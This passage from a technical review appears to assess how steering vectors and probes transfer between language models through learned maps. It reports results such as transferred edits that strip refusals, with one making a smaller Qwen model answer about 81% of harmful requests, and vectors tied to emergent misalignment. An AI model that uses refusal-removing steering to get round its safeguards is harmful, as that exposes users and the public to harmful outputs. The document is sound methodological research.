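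Some of this effect may be a general tendency to refuse. Before any edit, the 3B model refused 3.2% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. It refused 8.6% with its own edit and 14.5% with the transferred one. Edits that removed refusals also transferred unevenly. One from Qwen2.5-7B made Qwen2.5-1.5B answer about 81% of harmful requests, but no transferred edit had much effect on Gemma-2-2B. These edits tended to work best within a model family, which could be because the relation between families is nonlinear or because the regressions had too little data.

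In *ExpertSteer*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use what they call an autoencoder, but its encoder and decoder are both affine, so the method is not evidence for nonlinear maps. It takes a steering vector from an expert model, such as one trained on medicine, and adds it to a general model, the target. The encoder learns to compress the expert's states to the target's width so that the decoder can restore them, but training never uses the target's states. Adding any invertible matrix M after the encoder and M⁻¹ before the decoder would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not align the encoder's output with the target's axes.

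If the two models have the same width, the method adds the expert's vector without mapping it. It also steers the pairs of layers that share the least information, on the theory that the target has the most to learn there. Vectors from Llama experts raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 49.7 to 54.0 on medical questions and from 65.5 to 70.9 on financial ones, even though, by the usual reasoning about transfer, both choices should fail between model families.

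The gains may not come from the expert's knowledge. The researchers used development data to choose among up to 90 combinations of layer count and steering strength, so even an arbitrary vector might help on a benchmark. Every mapped vector also includes the encoder's offset, regardless of the expert. Vectors from experts did beat vectors from general models, which suggests that the source matters somewhat. Tuning random vectors of the same length in the same way would show how much it matters.

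### When a flexible map manufactures agreement

A flexible enough map can make two models look alike when they aren't. Kotama and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues, who found that stitching can succeed between networks trained on different tasks, between images and recordings of birdsong, and even from randomly generated clusters of points. In such cases, much of the agreement comes from the stitching layer itself.

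A nonlinear map used to transfer steering vectors might work only as a classifier. Suppose one fitted on refusal data detects only whether a request is harmful, and outputs the target's average state for harmful or for harmless requests. Any source vector that flips the classification then changes the output by the difference between those averages, which is the target's native vector. The transfer would succeed, but it would show only that the source's states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A dense linear map can do something similar when it is fitted on fewer texts than it has dimensions, as were the maps that Huang and colleagues fitted on each concept's own examples, but a nonlinear map can do it even with plenty of data.

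In the simplest control, Kotama and colleagues shuffled the pairs, matching each RWKV state with Pythia's state for a random other token. The correlation between the two models' codes fell from 0.90 to 0, and R² fell from about 0.56 to −0.59 in one direction and from 0.59 to −0.61 in the other. So the adapter's output depends on the particular token and isn't just a typical state.

A full shuffle wouldn't show whether the map only learned to separate the classes, though, because random pairing destroys the class labels too. That test would require shuffling within each class, so that each harmful request is paired with a different harmful request, and then refitting the map. If the refitted map steers just as well, the class labels were enough to fit it.

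Running a state through the adapter and back into its own model shows how much the adapter loses. In this test, with the switch after five layers, Pythia's SciQ accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.8%, so differences between RWKV and Pythia can't explain the whole gap between Pythia and a joined model. Another useful control is a source network with random weights. Its states still depend on the words in the prompt, so its score would show how much a flexible map can achieve from the words alone.

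Kotama and colleagues argue that their adapter didn't create the agreement, because a plain affine map already predicts about half the variance on new text. That is good evidence of a real correspondence, though the new text came from the same dataset, Alpaca. It is also evidence that much of the correspondence is linear.

Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on ordinary conversations instead of refusal data, so the classifier objection applies less to their steering test than to the backdoor test. Their results are the best evidence here that a more flexible map steers better. To show that the flexibility is responsible, they would need to compare the flexible map with a well-regularised linear map that uses the same layers and conversations.

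## What predicts whether a transferred vector will steer

Whether a transferred steering vector works depends on how the target's later layers respond to the single vector Wv. A map does not need to predict the target's states well for the transfer to succeed, and predicting them well does not guarantee success.

### The first-order condition

Let J_T be the matrix of derivatives of the target's outputs with respect to its state at the steered layer. Each row belongs to one output, such as the score of one token, and gives how fast that output changes along each coordinate of the state. If we leave out the division by length, a small push of strength α changes the outputs by about

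α J_T W v

Suppose u is a vector with the desired effect. Wv has the same effect if J_T(Wv − u) is close to zero. W therefore needs to be accurate only along v, and its error there can be any vector that J_T maps close to zero.

R² instead weights an error by how much the source's states vary in the affected direction, whether or not v points that way. Suppose v lies along a direction whose counterpart accounts for 1% of the target's variance. A map that is perfect except that it sends this direction to zero has an R² of 0.99 but transfers nothing of v. A map that gets only this direction right and sends everything else to zero has an R² of 0.01 but transfers v perfectly. If it sent everything else to the wrong place, R² could be negative and v would still arrive intact. A map also has only one R² on a given text, so R² can't distinguish the vectors it preserves from those it loses. The same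 map between two Gemma models carried the German vector almost without loss but lost the Greek one.

Researchers usually divide Wv by its length, so an error that J_T maps to zero still weakens steering by making the useful component smaller. If the error is as long as the useful component and at right angles to it, the useful component falls to 71% of the length it would otherwise have, and α has to be 1.41 times as large to compensate. An error that leaves the desired behaviour unchanged can also have side effects on other outputs.

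For the same reason, the angle between Wv and the native vector is an imperfect guide to whether Wv will steer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out that rewriting a model's states in other coordinates can change the angles between vectors but doesn't change the effect each vector has on the output. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and steer the model equally strongly toward a behaviour.

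The condition holds only for small pushes, because J_T changes as the state moves. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models' states. At such strengths the first-order estimate is a rough guide, and only a steering test can show whether a vector works.

### Correction rates in 20 pairs of models

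Armstrong and colleagues compared fit with behaviour directly. They took the ridge map for each pair of models and looked at questions that the source answered correctly and the target got wrong. For each question, they ran the source, took its state at the last token, and mixed the mapped state into the target's:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α‖h‖ (W h_S/‖h_S‖ + b)

This differs from steering with a fixed vector because the push changes with each question and also removes part of the target's own state. At α = 1 it replaces that state completely. The source has just read the question and is about to answer it correctly, so its state may contain the answer, whereas a steering vector has to work for prompts the source has never seen.

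The correction rate is the share of these questions that the target then answered correctly. On TruthfulQA it ranged from 14.0% to 50.0% across the 20 pairs, with a mean of 25.2%. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems it ranged from 8.5% to 43.3%, with a mean of 25.5%. The correlation between R² and correction rate was −0.071. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from this that getting the direction right matters more than explaining variance.

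The first-order condition allows for this result, but the evidence is weak. With 20 pairs, a correlation of −0.071 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.4, and the pairs share models, so the true uncertainty is larger. The comparison also mixes differences between maps with differences between targets. Phi-3-Mini was the easiest target to correct on TruthfulQA for four of the five sources, although the five maps into it had R² values of only 0.278 to 0.303. The maps into Llama-3.2-1B had R² values of 0.353 to 0.417, but its best correction rate was 16.7%. On GSM8K, Llama had the higher best rate, 40.5% compared with 23.7% for Phi-3-Mini. Correction rates evidently depend a lot on how easily the target changes its answers on a given task, which could hide a real effect of the map. Comparing several maps into the same target would avoid this problem.

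The correction rates are probably too high. Each is the best result from 128 settings (16 layer combinations times 8 values of α), and the best setting was chosen on the same questions used to measure it. Suppose a pair has 100 questions and every setting has a true correction rate of 15%. If the settings were independent, the best would score about 24% by luck. Real settings are correlated and differ in quality, so the inflation could be smaller.

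There is also no random-vector baseline. The target originally got all of these questions wrong, so changing its answers can only raise the score. Mixing in the mapped state for a different question would show how much of the gain comes from information about the question being asked. Testing questions the target originally answered correctly would show how often the intervention makes its answers wrong.

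The paper's R² figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives means of about 0.50 for TruthfulQA and 0.40 for GSM8K, while its tables give 0.343 and 0.256 at 75% of each model's depth. An appendix lists values from 0.62 to 0.68 for each pair's best layers. Different layers and amounts of training data may explain the differences, but the choice of values could change the correlation with correction rate.

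### Why the maps failed on another domain

Armstrong and colleagues also tested each map on the other dataset. Maps trained on TruthfulQA had a mean R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps trained on GSM8K had a mean R² of −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The fit collapsed in all 20 pairs. They conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, and that a map has to be trained on the domain where it will be used.

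Too little data could produce the same collapse. The main fits used about 571 questions, and the cross-domain test used only 200, while the source states have between 3,584 and 8,192 dimensions. When a regression is fitted on fewer texts than dimensions, the map sends any part of a new state outside the span of the training states to zero. The states for arithmetic problems probably have a large part outside the span of the states for 200 questions about misconceptions.

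An extreme case shows how negative R² can then become. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the target's average states on the training and test domains, and let V be its total variance on the test domain. If the map recognises nothing in the new states, it predicts μ₁ for all of them, and

R² = −‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / V

An R² of −3.83 only requires the two averages to be about twice as far apart as a test state typically is from its dataset's average. That seems plausible, because every prompt ends with the word "Answer:", which keeps the variation within each dataset small.

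The paper's own figures support this explanation. The table gives the range of R² over the five sources for each target.

| Target | TruthfulQA map on GSM8K | GSM8K map on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.85 to −2.39 | −1.19 to −1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −8.17 to −7.87 | −3.23 to −2.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.06 to −2.51 | −1.31 to −1.12 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −1.93 to −1.81 | −1.67 to −1.49 |

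The error in the table hardly depends on the source model. If the maps were sending arithmetic states in wrong directions, the error would probably vary with the source. If the maps mostly predict the training average, the error depends only on the target's two averages and its variance, which is close to the pattern in the table. The smaller collapse from GSM8K to TruthfulQA would then mean that states vary more on TruthfulQA, which has more varied questions.

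This kind of error would not harm steering, because the averages cancel when W maps a difference between states. Scoring the predictions after subtracting each domain's average would show how much of the collapse remains. More training data would also help. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, maps fitted on 12,800 Wikipedia texts had an R² between 0.13 and 0.26 on TruthfulQA, which was not in their training data.

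### Steering vectors and probes need different maps

Steering adds a vector to a state, while probing multiplies a state by a vector to get a score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses a different transfer rule for each. It maps the steering vector forward through W, because changing the source's state by v corresponds to changing the target's state by Wv.

A probe w gives the source's state the score wᵀh_S. To compute the same score in the target, we have to work out the source's state from the target's. This takes a second regression in the reverse direction, h_S ≈ W_rev h_T + b_rev. Substituting it into the score gives

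wᵀh_S ≈ (W_revᵀ w)ᵀ h_T + wᵀb_rev

The target probe is therefore W_revᵀw. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the target stores the source's first coordinate at three times its size and leaves the second unchanged. The steering vector (1, 1) should become (3, 1). The probe (1, 1), which adds the two coordinates, should become (1/3, 1) to undo the stretch. The two results are 53 degrees apart, but their dot product is 2, the same as for the original pair, so adding the transferred steering vector raises the transferred probe's score by the same amount as in the source.

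The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, because a rotation's reverse map is its transpose. For other maps, using the wrong rule can ruin the result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* moved probes into Gemma-3-12B with both rules. Probes moved with the forward map, the wrong rule for probes, reached between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, while probes moved with the correct rule reached 86% to 91%. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect (−13% to 7% of the native effect), while those moved with the forward map had 62% to 81% of the native effect.

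### Transfer between three model families

The same study asked which of the two transfers better between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The maps never saw text about the concepts, so the test is harder than one in which the fitting data already contains the behaviour. The probes were not mean differences. A mean difference can include directions along which texts of the same class vary widely, and this variation makes its readings unreliable. The study therefore used probes of the form

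(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives low weight to directions with a lot of variation, and a very large one gives back the direction of Δμ.

Within each model, the best probes had a moderate λ, and the best steering vectors lay closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, at the same level of side effect, the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. A first-order estimate, which assumed that the behaviour responds only to the part of a push along Δμ, predicted most of this pattern. Across values of λ, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in the six combinations of model and concept. It underestimated the effects of some directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, and of most directions in Gemma.

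The table shows the results between models. The probe columns give the share of the target probe's above-chance performance that the transferred probe kept. The steering columns give the effect of the transferred mean difference as a share of the native effect. R² is the forward map's score on each concept's texts.

| Source → target | Truth: R² | Truth: probe | Truth: steering | Sentiment: R² | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
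|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.16 | 81% | 64% | 0.33 | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.26 | 89% | 44% | 0.47 | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.14 | 83% | 54% | 0.24 | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.25 | 88% | 53% | 0.37 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.15 | 91% | 62% | 0.23 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.13 | 89% | 69% | 0.28 | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept between 81% and 91%, and steering vectors between 44% and 93%. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. But by the study's preset thresholds (at least 80% for strong sharing, under 50% for weak), nine cases were inconclusive, one counted as sharing only the probe, and two counted as sharing both.

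The two percentages are also hard to compare. The study measures a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. The targets' own probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, so close to the maximum of 1 that even a noticeably worse probe loses little AUROC. The transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the gap between the two classes' scores, measured relative to the scores' spread, and steering kept a smaller share in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps may also cause part of the steering loss, because they fit these texts worse than they fit Wikipedia.

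These figures give a second test of whether R² predicts steering. The R² and steering columns have a correlation of about −0.80 for truthfulness and 0.11 for sentiment. For truthfulness, the Llama-to-Gemma map has the highest R² and the weakest steering. Six values from three models can't establish a negative relation, but they don't support choosing a map by its R². Over all 12 cases the correlation is 0.39, because the maps fit sentiment texts better than truthfulness texts and also transferred sentiment vectors better.

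Gemma also provides the clearest example of an error that does not affect the later layers. The sentiment vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen had 72% and 70% of the native effect in Gemma, even though their cosines with Gemma's own mean difference were −0.17 and −0.02. Gemma's mean difference is a poor probe for sentiment, with an AUROC of 0.63, and the study suggests that most of its length lies along directions unrelated to the concept. The transferred vectors could therefore lack those components and still steer in the right direction.

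The source vector can matter as much as the map. For sentiment, a transferred vector with a moderate λ beat the transferred mean difference in all six cases and had 79% to 120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference. For truthfulness, it did better in two cases and worse in the other four. The advantage for sentiment may be specific to this setup, because the advantage of a moderate λ without transfer shrank or disappeared when the study made the vectors from the same kind of text it steered.

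All of these pushes were small, changing next-token predictions on neutral text by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. The study measured shifts in the models' preferences, which may not change an answer. A further test used a vector for "unknown", meant to make a model decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. On questions where the model's wrong answers were unstable, the native vectors raised the refusal rate by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Transferred vectors achieved 30% to 79% of the native gain, so transfer between families can visibly change behaviour.

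### Full recovery with a negative R²

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports a transfer in which R² completely failed to predict steering. The experiments use messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. Models often give criticism to people who only want acknowledgement. Kwon trained a probe to tell the two kinds of message apart and steered with its direction.

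To transfer the direction from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon fitted a linear map on part of the same set of messages. The transferred direction had a cosine of 0.85 with Llama's own. Llama gave no unwanted feedback in 56% of held-out cases without steering and in 100% with the transferred direction. On the full set of 60 such messages, Llama's own direction had raised this rate only from 57% to 85%. Yet the map's R² on held-out states was negative.

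This can happen because, under the first-order condition, the map needs to be right only along the intent direction. But the fitting data came from a set of only 120 messages, all from the two classes, so the regression could reproduce Llama's own difference between the classes almost exactly, like the maps that Huang and colleagues fitted on each concept's own examples. The high cosine is therefore weak evidence that the models share an intent direction.

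A random direction of the same length raised the figure to 69%, so almost a third of the improvement didn't require the right direction. In a separate test with short replies, the strongest random direction did as well as Llama's own intent direction, although the intent direction did better with longer replies. Llama seems easy to push away from offering feedback. Kwon calls the transfer exploratory and treats the cosine as better evidence than the steering score.

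### Misalignment vectors that random pushes can match

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested whether a vector for this effect transfers between small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. The vector is the average state of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original on 115 prompts. Subtracting it should reduce "code spillover", the number of replies containing code that the prompt did not ask for.

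Each model's own vector removed between 21 and 51 such replies. Syed then fitted ridge maps on the same 115 prompts and tried all 12 transfers between models. Six of the transferred vectors removed between 13 and 46 such replies.

Syed compared each successful vector with three controls of the same length: a random vector, one at right angles to the tested vector, and one from the wrong layer or source model. A vector passed only if every control had less than half its effect. The native vectors in Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed. Gemma's failed against one random vector but passed against three others. All six transferred vectors failed. The table marks the controls that had at least half the effect of the transferred vector.

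| Source → target | Replies with code, before → after | Random | Right angles | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 79 → 33 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 → 27 | yes | no | yes |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 → 30 | yes | yes | no |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 → 56 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 → 35 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 → 69 | yes | yes | yes |

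Syed concludes that transferred vectors affect behaviour only by disrupting the target model. That may be true of these vectors, but the disruption could come from their length. In Llama, random vectors as long as the native one changed the count by at most 2, while a random vector as long as the one from Qwen lowered it by at least 23. Both are random directions in the same model, so the second was probably much longer. Syed added the mapped vectors without normalising their length and tried the same three strengths for all of them.

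Length might also explain why some models looked like better sources. Gemma's vector worked in three other models, Qwen's in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none. Fine-tuning had also separated the states most in Gemma, relative to their spread, followed by Qwen, Ministral and Llama. A larger shift in the source would tend to give a longer vector in the target. Four models aren't enough to confirm this, but it is a simpler explanation than a difference in how well the models' representations transfer.

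Random vectors may also have been more effective because Syed added the vectors at the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. No later layer can carry that change to other tokens, so it can only affect the choice of the first token of the reply. A large vector in almost any direction could prevent the reply from opening with code.

These results don't show that a shorter transferred vector would fail the controls. Syed recommends nonlinear maps or separate vectors for each model, but did not test a nonlinear map. Shortening the transferred vectors would be an easier first step.

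### The checks a transfer claim needs

A researcher should first test the target's native vector, at the same layer and with strengths chosen in the same way. We can't learn much about the map from a transfer if nothing steers the behaviour in the target. For example, *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) moved directions for habits such as self-correction from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering with four of them at nine strengths had no consistent effect. The mapping could be the cause, since the method matched tokens by nearest neighbour instead of fitting W by regression. But steering the target along its own directions for these habits might also fail.

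The contrasting examples can show, before any steering is done, that a vector may steer poorly. Braun found that steering within a model works better when the individual differences between paired examples point in similar directions. The native effect also needs to be large enough for the ratio of transferred to native effect to be meaningful. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, some transferred truthfulness vectors had 1.6 to 2.7 times the native effect, but only because the native vectors in that comparison barely steered.

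The next check is to send random source vectors through the same map. A random vector drawn in the target's own space is too weak a control, because W can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose W stretches one of 100 directions tenfold and leaves the other 99 unchanged. On average, about half the squared length of a mapped random vector then lies along the stretched direction, compared with 1% for a random vector drawn in the target. If that direction affects the behaviour, almost any source vector will seem to transfer. The researcher needs many random draws, because a single one can mislead, as it may have done for Gemma's native misalignment vector.

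Vectors for other behaviours make a stricter control than random ones. In a Qwen model, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that a task's own steering vector had a normalised effect of 0.544. A random vector of the same length scored 0.175, but three structured comparison vectors scored 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, none of the comparison vectors scored close to the task's own vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes another control by swapping the two sides of each contrasting pair with probability one half, then computing the vector as usual. This keeps the texts and the method the same but removes most of the behaviour from the vector.

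Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so native, transferred and random vectors should also be matched on their side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* adjusts each random vector until its effect on next-token predictions for other behaviours is within 10% of the steering vector's. The "unknown" experiment similarly matched random directions to the native vectors by their side effects on neutral text. The random directions raised refusals to answer by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the native vectors. Matching on neutral text can still miss damage to the task itself, so it is also worth counting how many correct answers the vector spoils.

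The map also has to work for behaviours outside its fitting data. Otherwise it may have learned the behaviour's direction from the target's own states, as it could have in the intent and misalignment experiments. A better test could use Kwon's data to fit a map from Llama to Qwen2.5-3B on the messages about praise and criticism, then transfer a direction for people who want to vent rather than get advice. Qwen's own direction for this raised suitable replies from 70% to 98%, so a transferred direction has room to improve on the 70% baseline.

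Finally, the steering test needs text that was not used to make the vector, fit the map, or choose the layer and strength. Kwon tested native steering this way, making all the choices on one half of the objects and scoring on the other, and the share of suitable replies in Llama still rose from 53% to 87%. Armstrong and colleagues could do the same by choosing among their 128 settings on half of the questions and measuring the correction rate on the rest.
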